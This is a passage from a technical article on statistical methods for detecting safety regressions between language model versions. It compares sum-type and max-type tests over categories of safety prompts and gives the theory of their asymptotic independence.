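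Kübler and colleagues obtain p-values for such averages by randomly reversing the signs of the differences many times. The p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of reversals and *b* is the number that produce a total at least as large as the real one. It cannot fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so a threshold of 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 reversals, and preferably many more.

Taking the majority label for each prompt is simpler but discards information. If a prompt's unsafe rate rises from 10% to 40%, the majority label is still "safe", yet a user who asks once is four times as likely to get an unsafe answer. Users can also ask again. Among the prompts that ever drew full compliance in Larsen's experiments, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

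### Severity ratings

Averages can also preserve differences in severity that a safe-or-unsafe label removes. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers rated responses as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. If a model's responses went from borderline unsafe to unsafe, a binary rule that counted both as unsafe would show no change. With numerical ratings, the sign-reversal test could detect the decline.

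Keeping full scores instead of reducing them to pass or fail can make a test much more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues tested a low-precision model on questions that invite common misconceptions, scoring on a continuous scale how closely its answers matched correct ones. The full scores gave a p-value of 0.00001, while the pass-or-fail scores gave 0.042.

Numerical ratings require a judgment about how much worse one level is than another. Scoring the four levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 treats a move from safe to borderline safe as equal to a move from borderline unsafe to unsafe. Binary labels require a judgment about where to divide safe from unsafe. In Larsen's experiments, 17.8% of prompts changed label at least once across all settings when partial answers counted as unsafe, compared with 11.4% when partial answers counted as safe. The evaluator should fix the scale or the dividing line before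 seeing the results.

### Dropping prompts that never change

Since unchanged outcomes do not affect the score, prompts whose outcomes almost never change cost money to run but add little evidence. Kübler and colleagues tested a way to remove such prompts from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 exam questions. They ran the original model ten times at a low temperature and dropped the 5,604 questions whose result never varied. This nearly halved the benchmark, but the remaining questions still contained 86% and 89% of the changed outcomes in two modified versions of the model.

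The missing 11–14% would be a greater concern in safety testing. This procedure first removes the prompts that the old version always refuses, but a sparse regression may consist of exactly those prompts. If an update stops the model refusing one kind of request, its behaviour will change where it used to be most stable. If the evaluator had removed every stable prompt, Larsen's self-harm category might have almost disappeared from the suite.

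Trimming can also bias the comparison if the evaluator reuses the responses that determined which prompts to keep. A prompt that is almost always safe stays in the suite only if the old version happened to fail on it at least once. The reused responses therefore make the old version look less safe than it is, which can hide a regression. Rerunning the old version on the remaining prompts avoids this bias. However, *b* − *c* divided by the number of remaining prompts will still overstate the change across the full suite, because the prompts least likely to change have been removed.

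A trimmed suite may be worth the risk for frequent checks during development, especially if it keeps a random sample of the stable prompts in every category. For a release decision, the evaluator should run the full suite, because trimming removes the prompts most likely to reveal a rare but serious failure.

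## Adding up the evidence or looking at the worst category

Once every category in the invented suite has a score, the evaluator has to make one decision from 100 numbers. A sum-type test can add these numbers in several ways, which can give very different results on the same data.

### Pooling and equal weights

The simplest sum-type test ignores the categories. The pooled test of Kübler and colleagues counts the newly unsafe prompts in the whole suite (*B*) and the newly safe ones (*C*), and applies the exact test to these totals as if they came from one large category. The corresponding score is

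Z(pooled) = (*B* − *C*) / √(*B* + *C*)

An evaluator can instead add up the category scores with equal weights:

Z(equal) = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √*K*

The sum of *K* independent scores, each with variance one, has variance *K*, so dividing the sum by √*K* gives it variance one. If nothing has changed, both statistics are roughly standard normal, and a test at the 5% level reports a regression when its statistic exceeds 1.645.

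The pooled score is also a weighted sum of category scores, in which a category with *n* changed outcomes has a weight proportional to √*n*. When every category has about 20 changed outcomes, the two tests nearly agree. They differ when one category changes a great deal. Suppose the old version failed on 20 of the 200 prompts in a category and the new version fails on all of them. The 180 new failures give a category score of 13.4, but this adds only 1.34 to the equal-weight statistic. The equal-weight test then raises an alarm 38% of the time, compared with 99% for the pooled test.

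Equal weights have an advantage when some categories are much noisier than others. For example, most of Larsen's copyright requests got inconsistent responses, and a large category like that would produce much of the noise in a pooled test even if the regression were in another category.

The best weights are proportional to the expected category scores, which nobody knows in advance. Pooling is therefore best if the same share of changed outcomes goes the wrong way in every category. *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes* (Lachin, 2014) cites a proof that the equal-weight sum is the safest choice when the evaluator has no idea what scores to expect, because it has the smallest worst-case loss of power compared with the best weighting. The proof assumes that no outcome gets worse while another improves and that the errors are independent or positively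 correlated.

Lachin's main example is a diabetes trial. After three years, 18.2% of patients on a lifestyle programme and 20.1% of those on the drug metformin had metabolic syndrome, a diagnosis that requires three of five risk factors. That difference has a one-sided p-value of 0.22. Adding up separate scores for the five factors gives a p-value of 0.013. Most of the evidence came from two factors, and a Bonferroni correction of the smallest of the five p-values would give 0.0075. The sum therefore gave much stronger evidence of a difference than the composite diagnosis, but no stronger than the strongest factor after correction.

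A plain average of the categories' unsafe rates, which many developers report, is a third kind of sum. It gives small and large categories the same weight, even though a small category's rate is much less certain. In *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies*, Pan (2013) simulated a test that adds up estimated effects in this way, with the same true effect on two outcomes. The test detected the effect 52% of the time with 100 observations of each outcome, but only 30% of the time with 25 of one and 175 of the other.

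### Cancellation and squared scores

In all these sums, improvements offset regressions. When both of Pan's outcomes had an effect of 0.6, the sum had 52% power. When the second effect was −0.3, the sum's power fell to 11%, while a max-type test still had 29%. *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* likewise found that a standard sum test works better when all effects share a direction. It proposed that researchers who expect effects in different directions predict each direction beforehand.

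Squaring the scores prevents cancellation. Most of the statistical literature on combining sums and maxima, including Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, uses the sum of squares:

Q = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_K²

If nothing has changed and the scores are independent, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with *K* degrees of freedom, which has mean *K* and variance 2*K*. For 100 categories, the 5% threshold is 124.3.

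A score of −3 adds as much to Q as a score of +3. Under the normal approximation, the distribution of Q depends on the true changes only through the sum of their squares. An update that makes every category safer, lowering each expected score by 0.5, therefore produces the same distribution as one that raises a single category's expected score by 5. In both cases the sum is 25, and the test raises an alarm about half the time. Ignoring direction is acceptable in a search for genes whose activity differs between two groups, where either direction is interesting, but not in a safety regression test.

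The remedy is to square only the positive scores and count the others as zero:

Q₊ = max(z₁, 0)² + max(z₂, 0)² + … + max(z_K, 0)²

Half of an unchanged category's scores are negative and contribute nothing. Since z² has mean 1 and z⁴ has mean 3, a single term has mean 1/2 and variance 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. If the categories are independent, the sum has mean *K*/2 and variance 5*K*/4. With a small number *n* of changed outcomes, the variance of a term is 5/4 − 1/*n*, which is still close to 5/4 when *n* is only 20.

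*Asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic with inequality-constrained nuisance parameters* (Bertinelli Salucci, 2026) gives the full distribution of Q₊. The number of positive scores has the same distribution as the number of heads in *K* tosses of a fair coin, and if *j* scores are positive, Q₊ is chi-squared with *j* degrees of freedom. For 100 categories, this gives a 5% threshold of about 69.6. A normal approximation with mean 50 and standard deviation 11.2 would give 68.4, which raises the false alarm rate to about 5.9%.

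Lachin objects that statistics of this kind set every negative score to zero, however negative, and calls this an "unsavory feature". In a drug trial, where positive scores are benefits, a drug could pass if it greatly helped one condition but made another much worse. The objection does not apply to a safety comparison, where positive scores are harms, because a large improvement on hate speech is no reason to withhold an alarm about self-harm.

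Kübler and colleagues use another sum, Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln *p* over the categories' exact p-values. If those p-values were continuous, the total would be chi-squared with 2*K* degrees of freedom. A category that clearly improved has a p-value near 1 and adds almost nothing to the total, so it does little to offset regressions elsewhere. But exact p-values from small counts are too large on average, and this error adds up across categories. With 20 changed outcomes per category, the total for an unchanged suite averages 163 instead of 200, while the threshold is 234. False alarms almost never occur, and power against the dense regression falls from 0.86 to about 0.2. Kübler and colleagues noticed only slight conservatism because their simulated tasks had at least 500 questions each. An evaluator using Fisher's method on small categories should simulate its threshold.

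### The largest score

A max-type test uses M, the largest of the category scores. It raises an alarm when M exceeds a threshold *t*, and a suite of independent, unchanged categories stays below *t* only if every score does. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the probability of this is

P(M ≤ *t*) = Φ(*t*)^*K*

Setting Φ(*t*)^*K* to 0.95 with *K* = 100 requires Φ(*t*) = 0.95^(1/100) = 0.99949, so *t* is 3.28. The Bonferroni correction gives nearly the same threshold, 3.29. The threshold rises slowly with the number of categories, from 2.63 for 12 to 3.88 for 1,000. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) explains that the threshold for tests of this type grows only as the square root of log *K*.

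Improvements cannot cause false alarms here, since they only make high scores less likely. But they make the test somewhat too strict, because the threshold still allows for categories that have no real chance of producing the maximum. *Exact Testing of Many Moment Inequalities Against Multiple Violations* (2019) adds a preliminary step that removes such comparisons. The gain would be modest in the invented suite. If half of the categories had clearly improved, the threshold could fall from 3.28 to 3.08 at best.

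The figure of 3.28 is exact for normal scores but approximate for real ones, which come from counts. Kübler and colleagues avoid the approximation by simulation. They keep the observed number of changed outcomes in each category, toss a fair coin for each outcome, calculate all the scores and record the largest. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of simulated maxima that are at least as large as the real one. The simulation also accounts for categories of different sizes. The p-value can be exactly zero, as it was for three badly degraded models, if no simulated maximum is as large as the real one. Adding one to both the number of such maxima and the number of rounds prevents this.

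Theoretical papers usually replace the exact calculation with a limit. Feng and colleagues show that, as *K* grows, the largest squared score minus 2 ln *K* plus ln ln *K* approaches a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extremes. This gives a threshold for the largest squared score at false alarm rate α:

*t*² = 2 ln *K* − ln ln *K* − ln π − 2 ln ln(1/(1 − α))

Squared scores again treat improvements and regressions alike. Chen, Liang and Feng (2022) note in *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* that their theorem on the joint behavior of a sum and the maximum also holds if the largest signed score replaces the largest absolute one.

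The limit is a poor approximation at realistic sizes. The table compares the limit's threshold for the largest absolute score with the exact threshold, assuming independent normal scores and an intended false alarm rate of 5%.

| Categories | Threshold from the limit | Exact threshold | True false alarm rate with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 4.0% |
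| 1,000 | 4.08 | 4.05 | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.46 | 5.45 | 4.7% |

Fisher and Tippett first studied this problem in 1928, and *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) quotes them on the "extreme slowness" of the approach to the limit. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, prove that with the usual constants the largest error in the distribution of the maximum shrinks like (ln ln *K*)² / (16*e* ln *K*). This expression is about 0.012 for 100 scores and still about 0.011 for a million.

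Once other approximations enter, the test can raise too many false alarms instead of too few. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with normally distributed data and 100 observations per variable, their max-type test had a false alarm rate of 5.3% with 200 variables and 8.2% with 600. With 200 observations per variable, the rate for 600 variables was 4.9%. Estimating each variable's standard deviation from few observations makes extreme scores more common, which probably outweighed the limit's tendency to produce too few false alarms. Small counts can also raise the false alarm rate in a safety suite. A computer can simulate the coin tosses in seconds, so there is no practical reason to use the limit.

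### What each test detects

A category's shift is the expected value of its score. The invented suite's dense regression gives all 100 categories a shift of 0.3, and the sparse regression gives one category a shift of 5. The third scenario below combines the sparse regression with a slight improvement, a shift of −0.3, in the other 99 categories. The figures are the probabilities of an alarm at the 5% level, calculated using normal approximations and assuming the categories are independent.

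| Statistic | Dense regression | Sparse regression | Sparse regression, others slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.91 | 0.21 | below 0.01 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.91 | 0.13 | below 0.01 |
| Fisher's method (continuous p-values) | 0.86 | 0.40 | below 0.01 |
| Sum of squares | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Sum of positive squares | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Largest score | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The dense regression gives the equal-weight statistic a mean of 100 × 0.3/10 = 3. This is 1.36 above the threshold of 1.645, so the statistic, which is normal, exceeds the threshold 91% of the time. The sparse regression gives it a mean of only 0.5. The threshold for the maximum is 3.28. A category with a shift of 0.3 exceeds it with probability 0.14%, so the probability that at least one of 100 such categories does is 13%. A single category with a shift of 5 exceeds it about 96% of the time.

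The pooled test does a little better than equal weights against the sparse regression because the 38 new failures count as changed outcomes, which increases the affected category's weight. The sum of squares is weak against the dense regression because a shift of 0.3 is only 0.09 when squared.

The sum of positive squares looks like a reasonable compromise in the first two columns, but the third column shows its weakness when the other categories improve slightly. An unchanged suite contributes about 50 to this sum by chance, and the threshold of 69.6 allows for that. Slightly improved categories contribute only about 30, so the regressed category has to contribute about 20 more to reach the threshold. The sum of squares detects this regression more often than before, but only because it counts the improvements as evidence of harm. Only the largest score is unaffected by the improvements,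 which matters because the published comparisons show that real updates usually bring gains and losses together.

If *m* categories each have a shift of δ, the mean of the equal-weight statistic is *m*δ/√*K*, so the test works when the total shift is large compared with √*K*. With 100 categories, 80% power requires a total shift of about 25, regardless of how it is divided among them. The maximum works when a single shift clearly exceeds the largest scores expected by chance, which are roughly √(2 ln *K*), or 3.0 for 100 categories. For this test, 80% power requires a shift of about 4.1 in one category. If the affected categories have equal shifts, the two tests are equally sensitive when about a dozen categories are affected.

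These quantities diverge as suites grow. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compare the sum of squares with the maximum when at most one shift is present. The sum of squares needs a shift of about *K*^(1/4), and the maximum needs one of about √(2 ln *K*). For 10,000 categories these are 10 and 4.3, and a linear sum would need a shift of order 100. These formulas give only orders of magnitude. For 100 categories they give 3.2 and 3.0, although the table shows that the maximum is far more powerful. Arias-Castro and colleagues also explain why neither test can replace the other. The sum of squares has the best guaranteed power when only the total size of the squared shifts is known, and for large *K* the maximum has the best guaranteed power when only the size of the largest shift is known. *Enhanced power enhancements for testing many moment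 equalities* (2024) adds that regressions between the dense and sparse extremes can be hard for both tests to detect.

Simulations modeled on language model benchmarks show the same pattern. Kübler and colleagues generated suites of up to 20 tasks, with 500 to 10,000 questions per task and a 10% change rate. The pooled test had the most power when 52% of the changed answers went wrong in every task. The test based on the largest score had the most power when 58% went wrong in one task and the other tasks were unchanged.

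They also published the counts for real models, so all the statistics can be compared on one case. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's results on six benchmarks changed when its weights were stored at 8-bit precision.

| Benchmark | Newly wrong | Newly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 79 | 83 | −0.3 |
| GPQA | 17 | 4 | 2.8 |
| IFEval | 30 | 26 | 0.5 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 138 | 163 | −1.4 |
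| MUSR | 10 | 3 | 1.9 |

Kübler and colleagues report p-values of 0.21 for the pooled test, 0.014 for the largest score and 0.013 for Fisher's method. From the same counts, the equal-weight sum gives about 0.022, the sum of squares 0.013 and the sum of positive squares 0.005. The pooled test's p-value is much higher than the others because GPQA and MUSR, where the model did worst, account for only 34 of the 1,126 changed answers, and the net gain of 25 on MMLU-Pro more than cancels their net loss of 20.

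The pooled test may not have missed a real loss. The study compared 17 model variants with their originals, and even if none of them had got worse, at least one would have a p-value of 0.014 or less about one time in five. But an evaluator who chose the statistic after seeing the data could have changed the result considerably, since p-values for the same model ranged from 0.005 to 0.21.

### How the suite is divided

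The pooled test gives the same result however the evaluator divides the prompts into categories, because every changed outcome counts equally. The other statistics can all change with the division. The table shows the sparse regression, with its 38 extra failures, under three divisions of the same 20,000 prompts.

| Division | Expected score where affected | Threshold | Power of the largest score | Power of the pooled test |
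|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 categories of 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.80 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 100 categories of 200 | 5.0 | 3.28 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 400 categories of 50, failures all in one | 5.8 | 3.66 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 400 categories of 50, failures spread over four | 2.5 in each | 3.66 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Merging categories lowers the threshold slightly but makes the regression harder to distinguish from chance changes in the other merged categories. Splitting categories helps only if the new boundaries follow the regression. If they cut across it, each category contains too little of the evidence to reveal it. For example, dividing by type of harm would suit an update that weakens refusals about drugs, but if the update weakens refusals in Swahili, the failures will be spread across every type of harm.

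This sensitivity also allows abuse. A developer who had seen the results could merge a category with a bad result into four that showed little change, and a critic could keep redrawing the boundaries until some category looked alarming. The test itself would be valid in both cases, but the choice of categories would not be, so the categories have to be set before the comparison.

An evaluator who is unsure how to divide the prompts can include several divisions. Adding the 20 broad categories to the 100 original ones gives 120 scores and a Bonferroni threshold of 3.34, only slightly above 3.28. The scores overlap because each prompt belongs to two categories, but the Bonferroni correction remains valid. The evaluator can set a slightly lower threshold by simulation, tossing one coin for each changed prompt and recalculating all 120 scores from the same tosses. Adding the suite's languages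 and attack methods as further categories would also raise the threshold only slightly.

### Severity weights

So far, a new failure on rude jokes has counted as much as one on nerve agents. In a sum-type test, an evaluator can give category *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that reflects how serious its failures are:

Z(weighted) = (*w*₁z₁ + … + *w*_K z_K) / √(*w*₁² + … + *w*_K²)

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, uses such weights, counting mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. Its designers chose this ratio because it made the ranking of models most stable, so the weights are not an estimate of how much worse a severe harm is than a mild or moderate one.

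Strong weights reduce a sum's power against a dense regression. Suppose 60 of the invented suite's categories are mild, 30 moderate and 10 severe. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, the sum's power against the dense regression falls from 0.91 to 0.58, because most of the statistic now comes from the ten severe categories. Its power against a sparse regression rises from 0.13 to 0.39 if the affected category is severe, and falls to 0.06 if it is mild.

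In a max-type test, it is better to divide the permitted false alarm rate unequally among the categories than to multiply their scores by the weights. With multiplied scores, chance alone would often produce a weighted score above 60 in one of the ten severe categories, and a mild category would need an impossible raw score of more than 60 to match it. *Comparison of primary analysis strategies of randomized controlled trials with multiple endpoints* describes this unequal division for kidney transplant trials as a weighted Bonferroni procedure, with weights that the researchers fix in advance.

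With the same weights, a severe category gets 24/540 of the 5%, which lowers its threshold to 2.85. The thresholds are 3.18 for a moderate category and 3.74 for a mild one. The power to detect a shift of 5 is then 0.99 in a severe category and 0.90 in a mild one. Because extreme scores are so rare, a 24-fold difference in the permitted error moves the threshold by less than one point, and severity weights reduce the power of the maximum far less than that of the sum.

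But a category is only a rough guide to severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for AI agents that use tools, points out that a privacy failure may be a draft that someone can still delete or an irreversible disclosure. Grading the severity of each response avoids this problem. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI had a reasoning model rate unsafe responses on a four-level scale from negligible to high, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it was. An evaluator can then add up the per-prompt differences in these ratings instead of counting changed outcomes.

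The resulting sum may depend on very few prompts. With weights of 1 and 24, ten severe changes contribute as much variance as 5,760 mild ones, which makes the normal threshold of 1.645 unreliable. The sign-reversal test does not depend on that threshold.

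## Why the sum and the maximum are nearly independent

A sum-type test and a max-type test use the same category scores, so their false alarms may coincide. How often they do affects how often an evaluator who runs both gets a false alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate for each test, an unchanged suite would set off at least one of them 5% of the time if their alarms always coincided, 10% of the time if they never did, and 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²) if the tests were independent.

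The sum and maximum statistics become nearly independent as the number of categories, *K*, grows. The probability that both stay below given limits approaches the product of their separate probabilities, a property called asymptotic independence. The usual rules for combining the two p-values into one decision rely on this property.

The sum and the maximum are nearly independent because a single category contributes very little to a large sum. In the invented suite, the sum of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 10, while the largest score is typically about 2.5, so removing that category lowers the sum by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 10,000 categories, the sum's standard deviation is 100 and the largest score is only about 3.9, so removing it lowers the sum by about 4% of a standard deviation. *Joint sum-max limit for a class of long-range dependent processes*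 (2023) gives the same explanation, that each term is negligible in the sum and so the maximum should play no part in determining it.

The sum also gives little information about the maximum. If the sum of 100 scores is two standard deviations above zero, the average score is only 0.2. The chance that some score exceeds the max-type threshold of 3.28 then rises from 5% to about 9%. With 10,000 scores and the corresponding threshold of 4.41, the chance rises from 5% to only 5.5%.

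### Dependence at realistic sizes

For independent normal scores, the remaining dependence can be calculated exactly. Let S be the equal-weight sum, z₁ + … + z_K divided by √*K*, and let z̄ be the average score, so that S = √*K* · z̄. The largest score is the average plus the largest deviation from it:

M = z̄ + max(zᵢ − z̄)

When the scores are independent and normal with equal variance, their deviations from the average are independent of the average itself. The second term therefore adds nothing to the covariance of S and M, which is

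Cov(S, M) = √*K* · Var(z̄) = √*K* / *K* = 1/√*K*

*Covariance between variables and their order statistics for multivariate normal variables* (Rinott and Samuel-Cahn) provides a formula that gives the same answer and also works for correlated scores. The covariance between one score and the maximum is a weighted average of that score's covariances with all the scores, including itself, where each score's weight is its probability of being the largest. If the scores are independent, only the score's covariance with itself is nonzero, and it contributes 1/*K*. Summing over the *K* categories and dividing by √*K* gives 1/√*K* again.

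S has a standard deviation of one, so the correlation is this covariance divided by the standard deviation of M. For the table, that standard deviation comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The last two columns assume that nothing has changed and that each test has a 5% false alarm rate.

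| Categories | Standard deviation of M | Correlation of S and M | Both tests raise an alarm | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.98% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.48% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.32% | 9.7% |
| If independent | – | 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |

With 100 categories, both tests raise a false alarm together about twice as often as independence would imply, but this is so rare that the chance of at least one false alarm hardly changes. Grady and Smith (2003), in *A Higher Order Expansion for the Joint Density*, found in simulations that the sum and the maximum are "far from being independent" at moderate sample sizes, and derived a correction that describes their joint behaviour much better. For an evaluator who only needs to know how often at least one test raises a false alarm, assuming independence overstates the rate only slightly, even with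 12 categories.

The correlation between the sum and the maximum over *K* categories is roughly 1.1 √(ln *K* / *K*), which falls to 0.004 for a million categories. But the error in the Gumbel approximation to the maximum, which Ma and Tian calculated in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, barely shrinks between 100 categories and a million. An evaluator can avoid the Gumbel approximation by calculating or simulating each test's p-value at the suite's actual size, and assume independence only when combining the p-values. *Joint limiting laws for high-dimensional independence tests* (2015) also advises against using the final limiting distributions, because convergence to them is slow, and recommends an intermediate approximation.

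The sum of squares, Q, is more strongly related to the largest square, because squaring gives extreme scores more influence. For independent normal scores, Q is independent of the share that each category contributes to it. The largest square is Q times the largest share, W, so their covariance is

Cov(Q, QW) = E(W) · Var(Q) = 2*K* · E(W)

The covariance between the sum of squares and the largest square is twice the expected value of the largest square. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives correlations of about 0.78 for 12 categories, 0.47 for 100 and 0.22 for 1,000. A test based on squares therefore needs about 1,000 categories to have as low a correlation with the maximum as the equal-weight sum has with 100.

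Unequal weights lower the correlation instead. With the severity weights of 1, 8 and 24 from the earlier example, the correlation between the weighted sum and the largest unweighted score falls from 0.23 to 0.14. This happens because the largest score is equally likely to come from any category, but most of the weighted sum comes from ten of them.

### How the proof works

Proofs of asymptotic independence usually depend on the details of a particular statistical model. *A Note on the Finite-Exceedance Dependence Principle for Sum-Maximum Asymptotic Independence* (Shi, 2026) isolates a four-step argument that many of these proofs share.

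The proof starts by breaking the maximum into simpler events. M exceeds a threshold *t* exactly when at least one category's score does. Adding up the probabilities for single categories overstates the chance of this, because it counts some outcomes more than once. Subtracting the probability that both scores exceed *t*, for every pair of categories, understates it. Adding the corresponding probabilities for triples overstates it again, and so on. These alternating bounds are Bonferroni's inequalities. For the invented suite and a threshold of 3.28, the successive totals are 5.13%, 4.998% and 5.000%, so very few terms are needed. The same inequalities apply to the probability that the sum stays below some limit while at least one score exceeds *t*, so the proof only has to cover small sets of categories.

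For each such set, Shi constructs a substitute for the sum, leaving out the categories in the set and any others whose scores depend on theirs. The substitute is therefore exactly independent of whether the scores in the set exceed the threshold.

The third step is to show that the substitute is close to the original sum. If the scores are independent, leaving out *k* of *K* categories removes only *k*/*K* of the variance. But the two sums must also be close in the rare cases where the omitted scores are extreme, and Shi notes that a check of typical cases can miss a failure there. For normally distributed scores, the difference in these rare cases disappears as *K* grows. Scores above 3.28 average about 3.55, so omitting one changes the scaled sum of 100 categories by about 0.36.

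Finally, Shi transfers the result from the substitute back to the original sum. If the two differ by at most a small amount η, they can fall on opposite sides of a limit only when the original sum is very close to it. A standard normal sum lands within 2η of any given limit with probability at most about 1.6η, so the two rarely fall on opposite sides.

The Bonferroni part of the argument gives a bound that holds for any number of categories. For any limit *x* and any positive whole number *r*, the difference between

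P(S ≤ *x* and M > *t*) and P(S ≤ *x*) · P(M > *t*)

is at most D₁ + D₂ + … + D₂ᵣ + H₂ᵣ. Here Dₖ measures how far the sum is from independence of the event that *k* particular scores all exceed *t*, added up over every set of *k* categories. H₂ᵣ is the expected number of sets of 2*r* categories in which every score exceeds *t*. For the invented suite with *r* = 1, the three terms are about 0.72, 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points. Assuming independence therefore shifts the joint probability by at most 0.9 points, whatever the threshold for the sum. At the 5% threshold, the actual shift is about 0.23 points.

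### When scores depend on each other

According to Shi, results for independent variables go back to 1962. Later papers usually cite a 1978 theorem by Chow and Teugels, which covers independent variables with the same distribution. The next question was how dependent the variables could be before the result failed.

Most early results concerned sequences, such as measurements taken over time. Hsing (1995), in *A Note on the Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum*, proved that the two are nearly independent in long stationary sequences, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The proof assumes that the sum is approximately normal and that the sequence is "strongly mixing", meaning that terms far apart are nearly independent.

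Safety categories have no natural order, so the distance between two of them in a list means little. Feng and colleagues give the example of stocks in the S&P 500. Apple and Microsoft are far apart when the stocks are listed alphabetically by ticker symbol, even though their returns may be strongly correlated. An alphabetical list of types of harm would have the same problem.

Ho and Hsing showed that, for stationary normal sequences, asymptotic independence depends on the correlation between terms *n* places apart, multiplied by log *n*. The sum and the maximum are asymptotically independent if this product goes to zero as *n* grows, but not if it approaches a positive constant. Peng and Nadarajah, in *On the joint limiting distribution of sums and maxima*, extended the analysis to certain sequences in which the correlation fades so slowly that the product grows without limit.

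A simple model shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that every pair of categories has the same error correlation ρ, because a shared error *g* affects them all:

zᵢ = √ρ · *g* + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

where *g* and the eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The shared error raises or lowers every score together, so it moves both the sum and the maximum. It adds ρ to the variance of the maximum. The rest of that variance is roughly 0.82(1 − ρ)/ln *K*, which shrinks as the number of categories grows. The shared error is therefore negligible only if ρ is much smaller than 1/ln *K*, or in other words if ρ ln *K* is close to zero.

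Even a weak shared error can substantially raise the correlation between S and M. With 100 categories, the correlation rises from 0.23 at ρ = 0 to 0.51 at ρ = 0.05, about the same as for 12 independent categories.

Correlation within small groups of categories raises the covariance between S and M less than even a weak correlation across all categories. Suppose that each category's error correlations with all categories, including its correlation of 1 with itself, add up to the same total R. The formula from Rinott and Samuel-Cahn then gives a covariance of √(R/*K*) between S and M. If the 100 categories are independent, the covariance is 0.10. If they form 20 families of five, with an error correlation of 0.5 within each family and none between families, R is 3 and the covariance is 0.17. A correlation of only 0.05 between all pairs gives an R of 5.95 and a covariance of 0.24.

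When dependence is grouped, Shi's proof leaves out a whole family of categories each time instead of a single category. Shi cautions that keeping the family to a small fraction of the suite is not enough, because it could still account for much of the sum's variance or become unusually influential exactly when one of its scores is extreme.

For some sequences with stronger dependence, other researchers restored asymptotic independence by subtracting the average from the maximum. This removes a shared error, but it would be a poor fix for a safety test. If 99 categories improved greatly and one stayed the same, the unchanged category would be far above the average and could raise a false alarm.

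Independence also fails if the terms have infinite variance, because a few extreme terms then dominate the sum. Hsing contrasts this case with the finite-variance case in *On the asymptotic independence of the sum and rare values* (1995). Category scores cannot have infinite variance, since a score based on *n* changed outcomes cannot exceed √*n*. But an evaluator who adds severity ratings could have a similar problem if one catastrophic category outweighs all the rest.

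### The theorem for squared scores

Feng and colleagues (preprint 2022; *Statistica Sinica* 2024) proved a version that does not require the categories to have an order. Their result assumes that the scores z₁, …, z_K are jointly normal, each with mean zero and variance one. Let σᵢⱼ be the correlation between scores *i* and *j*, and let Σ be the matrix of these correlations.

The theorem also uses λmax and λmin, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. These are the largest and smallest variances a weighted sum of the scores can have when the squared weights add up to 1. Both are 1 when the scores are independent.

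The conditions must hold for some fixed constants *C* > 0, ϱ between 0 and 1, and τ between 0 and 1/4.

| Condition | Meaning for the categories |
|---|---|
| −ϱ ≤ σᵢⱼ ≤ ϱ whenever *i* and *j* differ | No two categories have nearly identical or nearly opposite errors. |
| σᵢ₁² + … + σᵢ_K² ≤ (ln *K*)^*C* for every *i* | A category can share much of its error with a few others, or very little with many. |
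| λmax is much smaller than √*K* / ln *K* | No common source of error affects a large part of the suite strongly. |
| λmin is much larger than (ln *K*)^*C* / √*K* | No category's score follows almost exactly from the scores of others. |
| λmax / λmin grows no faster than *K*^τ | The most and least variable weighted sums are not too far apart. |

Under these conditions, the following two statistics are asymptotically independent:

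(z₁² + … + z_K² − *K*) / √(2 tr(Σ²))

max(z₁², …, z_K²) − 2 ln *K* + ln ln *K*

The term tr(Σ²) is the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix, including those on the diagonal. It equals *K* when the scores are independent.

The conditions describe what happens as suites grow, so no single suite can strictly satisfy or violate all of them. For example, "much smaller" means that the ratio of the two quantities approaches zero. The conditions still help show which kinds of dependence cause problems. If every pair of categories has an error correlation of 0.05, λmax is 1 + 0.05(*K* − 1), or about 6 for 100 categories and 51 for 1,000. Over the same range, √*K* / ln *K* rises only from 2.2 to 4.6. Adding categories therefore moves such a suite further from the theorem's conditions.

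An evaluator can use estimated error correlations to bound λmax from above without calculating eigenvalues. As *Another Look at Bandwidth-free Inference* (2026) explains for a related pair of statistics, the largest eigenvalue is at most the largest row sum of absolute correlations. For the 20 families of five, every row sums to 3, and adding more families doesn't change this.

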